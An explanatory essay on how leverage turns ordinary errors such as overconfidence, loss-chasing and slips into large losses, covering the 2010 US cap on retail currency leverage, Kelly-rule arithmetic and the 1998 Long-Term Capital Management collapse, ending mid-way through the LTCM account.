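# How leverage turns ordinary human decision errors into large-scale disasters

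## What leverage is and how it changes the cost of a mistake

Leverage is the ratio between what a decision controls and what the person deciding puts in. The word comes from the lever, which turns a small push into a large force, and in finance it means investing with borrowed money. An investor with $1 million who borrows another $9 million controls $10 million, so one choice about where to invest affects ten times as much money. The input can also be something other than money. A programmer who spends a minute typing a command that ten thousand machines carry out has leverage. So does an officer whose order launches a missile, or someone whose two-line request sets a group of AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools over many steps) to work overnight.

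People misjudge things, overrate themselves and press wrong buttons all the time, and most of these errors do little harm because most people control few resources. The same misjudgement made with ten billion borrowed dollars can bring down a firm and hurt its lenders too. We can only tell from particular cases how far leverage explains such disasters, as opposed to greed, fraud, bad luck or inattentive supervisors. Understanding those cases requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

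### Leverage in finance

Financial leverage is the ratio of an owner's assets, or total market exposure, to the owner's equity, which is the owner's own capital and absorbs losses first. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), defined it as either assets over net worth or economic risk over capital. The second ratio covers exposure that the first misses. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in *Long-Term Capital Management* that the assets-to-net-worth ratio ignores activities such as the use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else. Someone who puts down $1 million on derivatives with a notional value of $20 million (the full value of what the contracts refer to) may have borrowed nothing, yet gains and loses like someone who owns $20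 million of the underlying assets.

The Financial Stability Board's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) calls leverage from borrowing "financial" and leverage from derivatives "synthetic". Both have the same effect on equity, so a sensible ratio counts both. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The financial sector* measures leverage as debt divided by assets. A ratio of 95% on that measure means 5 of equity for every 100 of assets, or an assets-to-equity ratio of 20 to 1. The bank Barclays was at about that level in 2023, while the carmaker Honda, with net worth a little over 45% of its assets, was near 2 to 1. Leverage varies more among hedge funds than their reputation suggests. The President's Working Group found that the large majority of those that reported were below 2 to 1, but in filings from September 1998 at least ten funds with over $100 million of capital were above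 10 to 1, and the most leveraged were above 30 to 1.

Leverage also has legitimate uses. Households borrow to buy homes, and some positions that count as leverage offset a risk the holder already has. A farmer who sells wheat futures against a standing crop has more exposure on paper but less risk from changes in the price of wheat. A high ratio shows how much a wrong decision could cost, but you also need to know whether the position adds to the holder's existing risk or offsets it.

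The return on equity is leverage times the return on the assets, less the borrowing cost on the borrowed part:

$$r_E = L\,r_A - (L-1)\,r_D$$

CORE Econ gives the example of a firm with $100 million of equity that earns 10% on its assets and borrows at 5%. Without debt, its owners earn 10%. With leverage of 10 to 1, meaning assets worth 10 times equity, they earn 55%, and at 20 to 1 they earn 105%, which is why people borrow. If the forecast was too optimistic and the assets return nothing, the investment itself loses no money, but at 20 to 1 the interest alone uses up 95% of the owners' equity.

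When the return on the assets changes, the interest bill stays where it was, so the return on equity moves by exactly *L* times as much. In an example from San José State University with leverage of only 1.5, a drop of four percentage points in the return on assets takes the return on equity from 11% to 5%, a drop of six. Over a day or a week the interest is small enough to ignore, and a fall of 4% in the assets does this to an owner who starts with 100 of equity:

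| Leverage | Assets | Loss | Equity left | Leverage after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 100 | 4 | 96 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 500 | 20 | 80 | 6 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 16 to 1 |
| 20 to 1 | 2,000 | 80 | 20 | 96 to 1 |
| 25 to 1 | 2,500 | 100 | 0 | no equity left |

The last column shows that an owner who does nothing after a loss ends up more leveraged than before, because the debt stays the same while the equity shrinks. The owner who began at 10 to 1 would have to sell 360 of the remaining 960 in assets, in a falling market, to return to that ratio.

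### Why ruin is worse than a large loss

The losses in the table grow in proportion to leverage, but the harm grows faster. An owner who has lost 20% needs a 25% gain to get back to the start, and one who has lost 80% needs a 400% gain. An owner who has lost everything has nothing left on which to earn a gain. This is ruin, a loss so large that the person cannot continue and so cannot recover it later.

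An investor can judge an asset correctly and still be ruined by borrowing too much to buy it. Suppose an asset gains 10% in nineteen years out of twenty and loses 4% in the other. An investor without debt should be glad to hold it for life. With leverage of 25 to 1, the first bad year wipes out the investor's own money, and the chance of getting through twenty years without a bad one is only about 36%.

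Even a temporary fall in price can ruin a leveraged owner. When the owner's equity runs low, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. An owner who cannot meet it has to sell at that day's price. If the price recovers a week later, the leveraged owner has already sold at a loss, while an owner without debt could have waited and lost nothing.

A leveraged mistake can also cost people other than the owner, and the owner's equity is a poor measure of how much. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put in, so lenders bear any losses beyond the equity, as CORE Econ explains. The Financial Stability Board describes two ways the harm then spreads. Forced sales push prices down, which triggers margin calls on others who hold the same assets. A borrower's default also causes direct losses for its banks and brokers, which may then sell assets or withdraw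 credit from others.

### What counts as an ordinary error

An ordinary error is a mistake that competent people routinely make without meaning to cause harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, bases its guidance on the assumption that everyone makes mistakes, however well trained and motivated. The errors that matter most here are overconfidence, loss-chasing and slips.

Overconfidence means rating one's own ability, rank or accuracy higher than the facts warrant. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish three forms that earlier research had treated as one. A student who thinks she got five questions right when she got three has overestimated herself. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs about anything are accurate, as when people give estimates with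 ranges that are too narrow.

People can overestimate their own performance while underrating themselves against others. Moore and Healy gave 82 people in Pittsburgh eighteen ten-question quizzes and paid them partly for guessing scores accurately. On hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average but believed they had scored 1.50. On easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Yet they placed themselves too low against others on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. The proposed explanation is that people combine what they expected beforehand with how the task felt. Someone who expected a 5 but felt that a hard quiz went more like a 1 might guess that she scored 2. She knows even less about other people, so she relies more on her expectation and guesses that they scored 3. She has then overestimated her score and underrated her rank. Calling people overconfident is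 therefore too crude, since a trader in a difficult market may expect far too much profit without thinking himself any better than his rivals.

Overprecision was more persistent, with confidence exceeding accuracy at every level of difficulty. Participants were 90.5% confident on average in the ranges they gave, but the true score fell inside those ranges 73.1% of the time. In earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite, 90% ranges held the right answer less than half the time. Practice did not obviously help. Participants saw the true scores after each round, but their estimates of their own scores did not improve over eighteen rounds.

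This is probably the form of error that leverage makes most damaging, since the amount a person can safely borrow depends on how wide the range of outcomes is. Suppose an investor is 90% sure that an asset will return between −4% and +12%, and borrows just enough to survive anything in that range. Assuming misses fall evenly on both sides, the investor is ruined about 5% of the time if the judgement is sound, and about 13% of the time at the hit rate in the experiment. An investor without debt who gets the width equally wrong has a somewhat worse year than expected. The experiment tested predictions of quiz scores rather than asset prices, and the hit rate rose to 85.6% once participants had taken the quiz, so familiarity with the matter seems to narrow the gap, though it did not close it.

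Screening out overconfident people also looks difficult. In a poster from the University of California, Berkeley, Li (2024) reported that overestimation and overplacement are not stable across tasks, though overprecision might be, depending on the measure.

Loss-chasing means taking larger risks after a loss to win it back. There is real evidence for it, but the evidence is less clear-cut than popular accounts suggest. *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task* cites a study in which 59.6% of all gamblers chased, and an experiment in which 70 of 203 people played until they had no money left, in a game designed so that anyone who kept playing would lose everything. In a simulated roulette game in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, players became more likely to place high bets as a losing streak lengthened. In companion experiments, players' confidence did not change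 significantly with the length of the streak, which suggests that people can raise the stakes without becoming more confident that they will win. If so, chasing is a separate failing from overconfidence, and someone who judges the odds accurately could still do it.

Records of real gambling partly contradict the idea that people chase their losses. In *Winning and losing in online gambling*, Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 10 million rounds by over 2,500 players of a commercial dice game. Players raised their stakes after wins and were more likely to stop after losses. The only sign of chasing was that they played faster after a loss. A laboratory finding by Imas, which Chen and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the conflicting evidence. People bet less after a loss that had already left their account and more while the loss was still on paper. If this holds outside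 the laboratory, it bears directly on trading, because a losing position remains a paper loss until the trader closes it.

A slip happens when a person means to do the right thing but does something else, such as pressing the wrong button or reading the wrong gauge. The HSE groups slips with lapses, such as forgetting a step, and notes that both are common in well-practised tasks that no longer need concentration. Training cannot eliminate them, but better design makes them rarer and less harmful. Experience is therefore weak protection. Someone who makes ten thousand entries a year and slips once in every ten thousand should expect about one slip a year throughout their career.

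Sabotage and theft are not decision errors, and neither is harm that someone knowingly accepts. Suppose owners with 5 of equity and 95 of debt can take a bet with equal chances of gaining 10 or losing 15. The bet loses 2.5 on average. But the owners gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only their 5 if it fails, so they gain 2.5 on average while the lenders lose 5. Economists call this moral hazard. Owners who take the bet have made no error, so training against overconfidence would not stop them. Moral hazard is also a serious rival explanation for many leveraged disasters, because high leverage creates the incentive to take such bets.

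The fact that someone broke a rule is not enough to tell which of these categories a case belongs to. The HSE finds that deliberate violations at work are usually well-meant attempts to get the job done, and rarely malicious. A trader who hides a loss breaks a rule on purpose, but may sincerely believe that next week's prices will cover it. That belief is an ordinary error, and it makes sense to judge it separately from the concealment. A bad outcome is even weaker evidence, because someone can take a good bet and lose through bad luck.

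### Concentration and reach

Reach is the total amount of money, machinery or people that one decision can affect. It does not necessarily increase with leverage. A student with $500 at 50 to 1 is highly leveraged but has a reach of only $25,000, while the manager of a debt-free pension fund has a reach of billions with little or no financial leverage.

Suppose a thousand people each control one unit of something, and each has a 1% chance of losing it through some error. If they err independently, the expected loss is 10 units, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)). The chance of losing more than 20 units is less than 1 in 500. If one person controls all thousand units and has the same 1% chance of making the same error, the expected loss is still 10 units, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all of them.

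Concentration alone changes the distribution of losses but not the average loss. Increasing the total amount people control raises the average. If each of the thousand people borrows enough to control ten units, for example, the expected loss is 100. Real cases usually involve both, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

When the average loss is the same, how the losses are distributed perhaps matters little if someone can absorb them and make them good. It matters a great deal once there is a point past which recovery stops, because losing a thousand units at once is then final, while losing ten a year for a century is a nuisance. However, one person in charge of a thousand units may be far more careful than a thousand amateurs, and can afford reviewers whom no owner of a single unit would pay for. If that care cuts the chance of error to 0.1%, the expected loss falls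 from 10 units to 1, but there is still a chance of losing all thousand at once.

The comparison also assumes that the thousand people's errors are independent, but people who read the same research or run the same software tend to go wrong together. If the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32, while the average stays the same. The Financial Stability Board worries about a version of this, which it calls crowdedness, where many funds hold similar leveraged positions and act alike in a crisis.

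### Checks, and four quantities for reading a case

A check is a limit, second approval, delay, alarm or separation of duties that can stop an error before it takes full effect. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the usual model of how checks fail, which comes from the psychologist James Reason. A series of barriers stands between a hazard and the harm, each barrier has holes that open and close, and harm follows when the holes line up. Three checks that each catch nine errors in ten let through one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. If all three rely on the same faulty report, they let through closer to one in ten.

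Reason's work also suggests that leverage is only part of the explanation for disasters. According to the American health research agency AHRQ, his analysis of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power showed that catastrophic failures almost never come from one person's isolated error. Most came from several smaller errors in a system with serious underlying flaws. Where one person's actions can have large effects, there are normally checks, so a disaster usually means that some of them failed, and the action that directly triggered it may explain the least about why it happened.

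Four quantities cover most of what one needs to ask of any case: how often the error occurs, how much it reaches, how likely a check is to catch it, and how long it runs before somebody does. Roughly,

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = f \times (1-c) \times R \times s(t)$$

where *f* is the number of errors a year, *c* the share that checks stop at once, *R* the reach, and *s(t)* the fraction of that reach lost by the time *t* at which someone intervenes. Take a trading desk that makes 50 slips a year, each touching $10 million. Checks stop 98% of them, and one that gets through loses 1% of the sum every hour for five hours. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, and halving any one of the four quantities halves it.

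The worst single loss, by contrast, is *R* × *s(t)*, which does not depend on how often errors occur or how good the first check is. Better training and an extra signature make the disaster less likely but do not reduce its size. Reducing its size requires capping the reach or stopping the error sooner.

The quantities also depend on one another, in ways that vary with the type of error. People often notice a slip quickly, so the damage depends on how much can happen in minutes. Overconfidence can last for years, because nothing looks wrong to the overconfident person, and colleagues who share the belief are poor checks on it. With loss-chasing, the reach grows as the error continues. Someone who doubles the stake after every loss is betting 1,024 times the original amount after ten losses in a row.

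## Retail currency traders before and after a cap on leverage

Overconfident trading costs money even when people borrow little or nothing. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown in six years to about $26,900 in the market and about $19,100 in the most active accounts, so the most active traders would still have nearly doubled their money.

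Barber and Odean argue that people who overrate what they know trade too often and pay a cost each time. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same returns. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha dispute that these results show overconfidence. The returns alone cannot show whether overconfidence is the cause, since people also trade because they need cash or enjoy it.

If people who borrow a lot also lose a lot, the borrowing may have caused the losses, or bad traders may tend to borrow more. Separating these explanations requires an outside change in how much people can borrow. A new American rule made such a change in October 2010 by capping leverage for retail currency traders.

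### A cap for Americans only

Retail currency brokers let individuals bet on exchange rates, such as the euro against the dollar, with small deposits. The market barely existed in the early 2000s, but by 2010 it handled an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion a day. Brokers charged nothing extra for leverage. They earned the spread, the gap between the prices they quoted for buying and selling, so they earned more when customers took larger positions. Leverage often reached 400 to 1, according to *Give ’em Enough Rope?* (Heimer 2015). US rules for buying shares allowed only 2 to 1.

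In January 2010 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed limiting retail currency leverage to 10 to 1. Most of the traders who commented objected. The final rule set the limit at 50 to 1 for major currency pairs and 20 to 1 for the rest, and brokers had until 18 October to comply. This was a mild restriction, since at 50 to 1 a 2% move against the trader can still wipe out a deposit. European regulators imposed no such limit at the time.

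Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, used the Europeans as a comparison group. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among people a rule does not cover from the change among people it does. The average American account lost 17% a month before the cap and 10% after it. European accounts also improved, from a monthly loss of 15% to 12%, so the cap does not explain all of the American improvement. Using unrounded figures, Heimer and Simsek estimated that the cap reduced losses by five percentage points a month.

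The records came from a social network for currency traders, identified by the pseudonym myForexBook to protect its privacy. The site copied trades directly from its members' brokers, so members could not leave out bad trades. The main sample covered 1,193 American and 1,479 European traders from May 2010 to April 2011.

The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the cap, and there is decent evidence that they would have. The two groups were similar in age, experience and trading style, and before the cap both used leverage above 50 to 1 on roughly 15% to 20% of their trades. Their average daily returns tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.44. The gap in their trading volume stayed close to zero leading up to the rule and widened just after it. Americans could not easily pass as Europeans, because brokers checked passports and bank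 accounts.

Still, the cap was a single event, and anything else that affected only American traders that autumn would distort the estimate. Heimer and Simsek therefore also compared traders who had used a lot of leverage with those who had used little. Volume fell by about 30% more among the heavy users, as one would expect if the cap was the cause.

### Smaller losses, mostly from lower costs

The cap reduced monthly trading volume across all American traders by 23%. The number of trades fell by only about 10%, so part of the drop in volume came from smaller positions. The gap in volume between Americans and Europeans narrowed from February 2011, so the long-run effect may be smaller.

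The cap made the most difference to the most leveraged fifth of traders. Before it, Americans in this group lost 44% of their accounts in an average month, while those in the least leveraged fifth lost 3%. Heimer and Simsek estimate that the cap improved the high-leverage group's returns by 18 percentage points a month relative to the low-leverage group, whose returns did not change significantly. They report this as a 40% reduction in losses (18 out of 44). At the remaining loss of about 26% a month, a trader would still lose 97% of an account within a year.

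Most of the saving seems to have come from lower trading costs. Brokers typically charged 0.02% to 0.05% of the position on each trade. At 50 to 1 leverage, a 0.02% charge is 1% of the trader's own money, and these traders made six or seven trades on each day they traded. Heimer and Simsek calculate that even at the lowest charge, costs explain about 60% of what high-leverage traders lost. If the charge was 0.03% or 0.04%, high-leverage and low-leverage traders did about equally well before costs.

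So the highly leveraged traders may have judged currencies no worse than anyone else. Like the households Barber and Odean studied, they paid trading costs to act on their judgements, but on positions many times larger than their savings.

Heimer and Simsek found no significant change in retail brokers' prices relative to prices in the wholesale market between banks. If brokers had raised their spreads to recover the lost business, that would have cancelled some of the cap's benefit. The brokers' spare capital fell by about 25% compared with similar firms without retail currency customers. This fits the view that the traders' losses had largely been the brokers' income.

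### Who benefited, and who ignored the warning

If overconfidence made people want leverage, the cap should have helped overconfident traders most. Heimer's 2015 paper tested this with three stand-ins for confidence, all based on behaviour before the cap:

- **Frequent trading with poor returns.** American traders of this kind improved by 0.38 percentage points per trade more than others did. For scale, the average trade in the sample lost about 0.26%.
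- **Strong reactions to the previous day's price swings.** Heimer found no significant effect for the more reactive half of traders, but an extra improvement of 0.58 points for the top tenth.
- **A central place in the site's friendship network.** Psychologists have linked social prominence to confident judgement. The extra improvement was 0.16 to 0.18 points, and it was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

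The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but causes other than overconfidence could also produce them. Someone may trade constantly and lose because they lack skill or enjoy the excitement, and a cap would help them too. The evidence that the cap helped bad traders is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they traded badly.

The CFTC's January 2010 proposal provides a second test, because it came with a public warning about leverage nine months before anyone had to comply. Traders probably noticed, since Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year peak that week. Yet Heimer found no detectable change in Americans' returns or in how often they used leverage above 50 to 1, and Heimer and Simsek found no significant change in trading volume.

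Heimer takes this as a sign of overconfidence, since people who are sure of their own ability assume that warnings are for others. I think that is plausible but not established, because traders who understood the risk and liked it would also have carried on. Europeans could read the news too, so if both groups heeded the warning, the comparison would not show it. It is clearer that a limit on leverage changed what people did, while a public warning about leverage had no detectable effect.

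### How borrowing lets people put off a loss

The evidence so far shows that leverage makes mistakes more expensive. In *Doing Less with More*, Heimer and Imas argue that it also makes one mistake more likely, the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen. One explanation is that people put off selling at a loss because it hurts.

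Suppose a trader holds a losing position and spots something better to buy. Without credit, the trader has to sell the losing position to pay for the new purchase. With credit, the trader can buy the new asset and keep the losing position, so leverage removes a reason to accept the loss.

Heimer and Imas tested this with the same 2010 cap, using about 270,000 trades by 480 American and 589 European traders between September and December. After the cap, Americans' disposition effect fell by roughly 13% to 15%. They closed losing positions more readily, while their willingness to take gains stayed the same. The Europeans' disposition effect did not change.

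The improvement appeared only in orders that traders gave on the spot, not in orders set in advance to close a position at a chosen price. That makes sense if traders find it hard to accept a loss in the moment, because an order placed earlier closes the position without a further decision.

The cap also improved the timing of trades, by 1.9 hundredths of a percent per trade before leverage and fees. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, though it was larger and more statistically significant among people who had previously used leverage of 50 to 1 or more. It is slightly at odds with Heimer and Simsek's rough calculation that returns before costs hardly changed. But the two analyses cover different periods and measure different things, and the improvement is only about the size of the lowest spread, so better timing and lower costs may both have helped, though the evidence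 for better timing is weaker.

Heimer and Imas then ran an experiment with 84 people recruited online. Each had 2,000 units of play money, which they could later exchange for dollars, to invest in six assets over about thirty rounds. In every round an asset rose 6% or fell 5%. Each asset had fixed odds, which participants had to work out for themselves. The only difference between the two groups was that one could borrow another 500 units.

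Participants who could borrow ended up about 200 units (80 cents) poorer and showed a stronger disposition effect, even though the loan raised their initial leverage to only 1.25 to 1. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism less well than the overall result, because access to credit did not significantly reduce willingness to sell losers across the whole group. The expected pattern appeared when Heimer and Imas looked only at people who chose to borrow, a self-selected group. The experiment's design also made keeping losers a bad strategy, because an asset that had fallen was more likely to have poor odds.

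*Biased by Choice* (Heimer and Imas, 2022), the published version of the work, reports that the findings held in two experimental settings. A model in *Dynamic Trading with Realization Utility* (Dai, Qin and Wang, 2023) also predicts that leverage makes investors more reluctant to realise losses and that limits on leverage reduce the problem. The model assumes that investors feel gains and losses when they sell, so it shows that the explanation is consistent but is not independent evidence that it is true.

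*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, used brokerage data and experiments to compare people's plans with their later decisions. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but then did the reverse. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to the plan in advance. This fits the evidence that people bet more while a loss is still on paper. Someone who borrows believing they will get out early if things go wrong may be honestly mistaken about what they will do.

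If this is right, leverage increases the scale of an error and also prolongs it, because it removes the shortage of cash that would otherwise have forced the trader to act.

### What it costs to overrate your edge

We can also calculate how much an overconfident estimate should cost a trader at different levels of leverage. Suppose the trader holds an asset at constant leverage *f*. The asset's yearly return exceeds the borrowing rate by μ on average and has a standard deviation, or volatility, of σ. The trader's average yearly gain above the borrowing rate is then μ*f*.

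Compounding takes some of this away. An account of 100 that gains 20% and then loses 20% ends at 96, and one that gains 40% and then loses 40% ends at 84. Doubling the swings quadruples the damage. More generally, a return *r* adds about *r* − *r*²/2 to the logarithm of wealth. Over short periods the average of *r*² is close to σ²*f*², so the account's long-run growth rate is

$$g = \mu f - \frac{\sigma^2 f^2}{2}$$

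The gain rises in proportion to leverage, but the drag rises with its square. Growth therefore increases until μ − σ²*f* = 0, at a leverage of μ/σ², and then falls. Choosing this leverage is known as the Kelly rule, and it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. With μ at 5% and σ at 20%, the best leverage is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, and growth is about 3.1% a year above the borrowing rate.

Now suppose the trader follows the rule but believes that the excess return is *m* instead of μ. Substituting *m*/σ² for *f* gives

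$$g = \frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The loss from the mistake grows with the square of the mistake's size. The table assumes a true excess return of 5% and volatility of 20%. For a starting sum of 100, the last three columns show the result after twenty years compared with what the same money would have grown to at the borrowing rate.

| Believed excess return | Leverage chosen | Growth a year | Median result | Average result | Chance of coming out ahead |
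|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.625 | 2.3% | 160 | 187 | 80% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 3.1% | 187 | 349 | 71% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0% | 100 | 1,218 | 50% |
| 15% | 3.75 | −9.4% | 15 | 4,252 | 29% |

A trader who thinks the excess return is twice its true value takes large risks and gets no growth. One who thinks it is three times its true value loses about 9.4% a year, even though the investment is good. A trader who thinks it is half its true value still gets three-quarters of the best possible growth.

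People can make these errors without being unusually arrogant. With volatility of 20%, an average return estimated from twenty years of data has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a careful person could easily believe the average return is 10% when it is 5%.

In this example, being too sure of the range of outcomes does even more harm. Someone who estimates the return correctly but thinks volatility is 10% when it is 20% chooses leverage of 5, because the rule divides by the square of volatility. The resulting growth rate is −25% a year.

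A cap helps because it keeps people from acting fully on their mistake. With no borrowing, everyone in the bottom three rows would hold the asset at a leverage of 1, and their money would grow at 3% a year. The trader who was right would lose about 0.1 percentage points of annual growth, and the one who believed the excess return was 15% would gain more than 12. But a cap hurts a trader whose large edge is real. If the excess return really were 15%, the trader's money would grow at about 28% a year without a cap and 13% with no borrowing.

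The currency traders were probably in a worse position than anyone in the table. Even the least leveraged group lost money, which suggests that the traders' average return after costs was negative. The best leverage for these traders was zero, and any increase made things worse.

### Assumptions and objections

The formula assumes that μ and σ stay constant, that the trader can borrow at the risk-free rate and adjust the position continuously at no cost, that prices never jump, and that lenders never demand cash at a bad moment. Most of these assumptions fail in real markets, usually to the disadvantage of traders with more leverage. For example, a losing trader in the formula keeps cutting the position and never quite loses everything, but real prices can jump past the point at which the trader meant to sell.

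Growth also rises and then falls with bet size when trading is not continuous. *How to Lose Money in Derivatives* (Lleo and Ziemba, 2014) uses the example of a bet that wins $2 with probability 0.4 and loses $1 with probability 0.6. A gambler's wealth grows fastest if they stake 10% of it each time, and its growth is almost exactly zero if they stake 20%.

Whether people *ought* to follow the Kelly rule is more disputed. Lleo and Ziemba hold that nobody should ever bet more than the Kelly amount, since that brings lower growth and higher risk, and they complain that even leading financial economists do not understand this. I think the economists have a reasonable reply. In the table, the average result keeps rising with leverage because a few enormous winners pull it up, while the typical trader is nearly wiped out. Someone who cares about the average, or who likes risk enough, can choose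 a leverage of 3.75 without making any mistake. The long run can also be very long, since 29% of those traders would still be ahead after twenty years.

This limits what the derivation shows, but overconfidence is still harmful. The trader in the last row chose 3.75 to maximise growth, not out of a taste for risk, but was wrong about the return. A common response is to bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which gives up some growth to leave room for error.

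### From small accounts to large institutions

The currency evidence may not apply to banks and hedge funds. The retail traders chose a risky market, used their own money and answered to nobody. Many did not last long, and the median trader in Heimer and Simsek's data has only four months of records. High trading costs explain much of what these traders lost, and professionals have lower costs. Professionals may also have a risk manager who can force a sale, unlike people trading at home.

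Other differences make institutions more dangerous. Retail currency traders are too small to move exchange rates, so their accounts can't show what happens when a fund pushes prices down by selling its own assets. They also can't show how losses spread to lenders, or how employees behave when they share in the gains and lose at most their jobs. The assumption that retail investors do not affect prices may also hold better for currencies than for shares. Retail investors accounted for more than a quarter of US share trading in the summer of 2020, according to Pelster (2024), a newer study of how individual investors react to trading constraints.

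Professionals also seem to make errors in selling. Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues examined institutional investors with portfolios averaging $573 million. These investors showed clear skill in buying, but their selling decisions did worse than random selling would have. The researchers suggest that the investors pay less attention to selling than to buying, which is different from being reluctant to accept losses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of borrowing, but it counts against the idea that skill in one part of the job protects a person from errors in the rest.

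The currency study is good evidence that access to leverage can cause ordinary traders to lose more, and that a fairly loose limit can reduce those losses. It is weaker evidence about why the traders wanted leverage. It suggests a mechanism to look for in large institutions, but it can't be used to estimate how much of any particular collapse that mechanism explains.

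## Long-Term Capital Management and Archegos: large borrowing on confident judgements

The retail currency traders were too small to move prices, and they lost their own money. But by September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund managed from Connecticut, held positions so large that it struggled to sell them without adding to its losses. Fourteen of its creditors and trading partners put $3.6 billion into the fund because they expected a default to cost them more.

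LTCM started in early 1994. Its partners had strong reputations in the markets and especially in the economic theory of markets. After fees, the fund returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997.

### Small gaps, large positions

Many of LTCM's positions were convergence trades, which are bets that the gap between two related prices will narrow. Two government bonds may pay almost the same amounts, yet one costs slightly more because it is easier to sell. The fund buys the cheaper bond and sells the more expensive one short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. If all bonds rise or fall together, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. The fund makes money if the gap narrows and loses money if it widens.

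The strategy depended on borrowing because a gap of 0.5% earns little on its own. At leverage of 25 to 1, it becomes a 12.5% return on equity, before interest and other costs. About 80% of the fund's balance-sheet positions were in G7 government bonds, which are among the safest assets, so the danger came from the size of the positions and the bet that the gaps would narrow.

At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36%, to $4.8 billion. The fund apparently kept its positions the same size, so the partners had chosen to raise its leverage. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets puts the resulting leverage at 28 to 1, with assets of $129 billion. If the fund had kept the money, the ratio would have been about 17 to 1.

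The fund also held futures, swaps, options and other derivatives. At the end of August 1998 these contracts had a notional value of more than $1.4 trillion, nearly 300 times the fund's capital in January. That figure exaggerates the risk, because two contracts that cancel each other out both add to the total.

LTCM's balance-sheet ratio was less unusual than it sounds, and it would not have been enough to identify LTCM as the firm in danger. The five largest investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998, and they survived that autumn. But the banks had other income and other sources of funding, and LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio.

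### August and September 1998

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest ones. The gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider in many markets at once.

By the end of July the fund had lost about 15% of its capital, leaving $4.1 billion. In August it lost another $1.8 billion, which was about 1.4% of the $125 billion of assets on its balance sheet but 44% of the capital it had at the end of July. The Working Group calculated leverage of more than 25 to 1 on 31 August by dividing that month's assets by January's equity. Based on the $2.3 billion of equity left, the ratio was above 54 to 1.

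LTCM looked for new investors but found none. By 21 September its main broker, Bear Stearns, had demanded extra collateral, and other trading partners were asking for as much as they could get. Further losses could have made LTCM default as early as Wednesday 23 September.

Four of the most exposed firms began planning a rescue on the 22nd. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided the meeting rooms and urged them to find the least disruptive solution, but it put in no money. A rival offer to buy the portfolio fell through on the 23rd, and fourteen firms then agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund and control of it. The original owners' remaining 10% was worth about $400 million, while their whole stake had been worth $4.8 billion in January. LTCM had estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades,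 between $3 billion and $5 billion.

### The estimate that failed

Before the crisis, LTCM said its fund was about as risky as owning American shares without debt, and that its returns were almost uncorrelated with the stock market's. Because the fund's assets were more than 25 times its equity, these claims could be true only if losses on some trades regularly coincided with gains on others.

The amount of protection this gives depends on how closely the trades move together. For *n* trades of equal size, each with standard deviation σ and with correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

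$$\sigma_p = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose a fund has 100 trades, each with a monthly standard deviation of 2%, and leverage of 25 to 1. These inputs are invented, but the last column uses LTCM's actual August loss of 44% of capital.

| Correlation between trades | Standard deviation, share of assets | Standard deviation, share of equity | A 44% loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
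| 0 | 0.20% | 5% | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.66% | 16.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.42% | 35.5% | 1.2 |

A fund in the top row really is about as risky as the stock market, and it should essentially never have a loss like August's. In the bottom row, such a loss is an ordinary bad month. Someone who estimates a correlation of zero from calm years will choose a leverage that is ruinous if the correlation rises to 0.5 in a crisis.

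According to the Working Group, LTCM had spread its money over many countries and markets, but nearly everywhere it was betting that spreads (the extra return investors demand for holding assets that are risky or hard to sell) would narrow. It reportedly had over 60,000 trades on its books, many of them in effect the same trade. LTCM and others underestimated the chance that these spreads would all widen together. They also used models built on recent, calmer data and assumed they could reduce positions quickly without moving prices.

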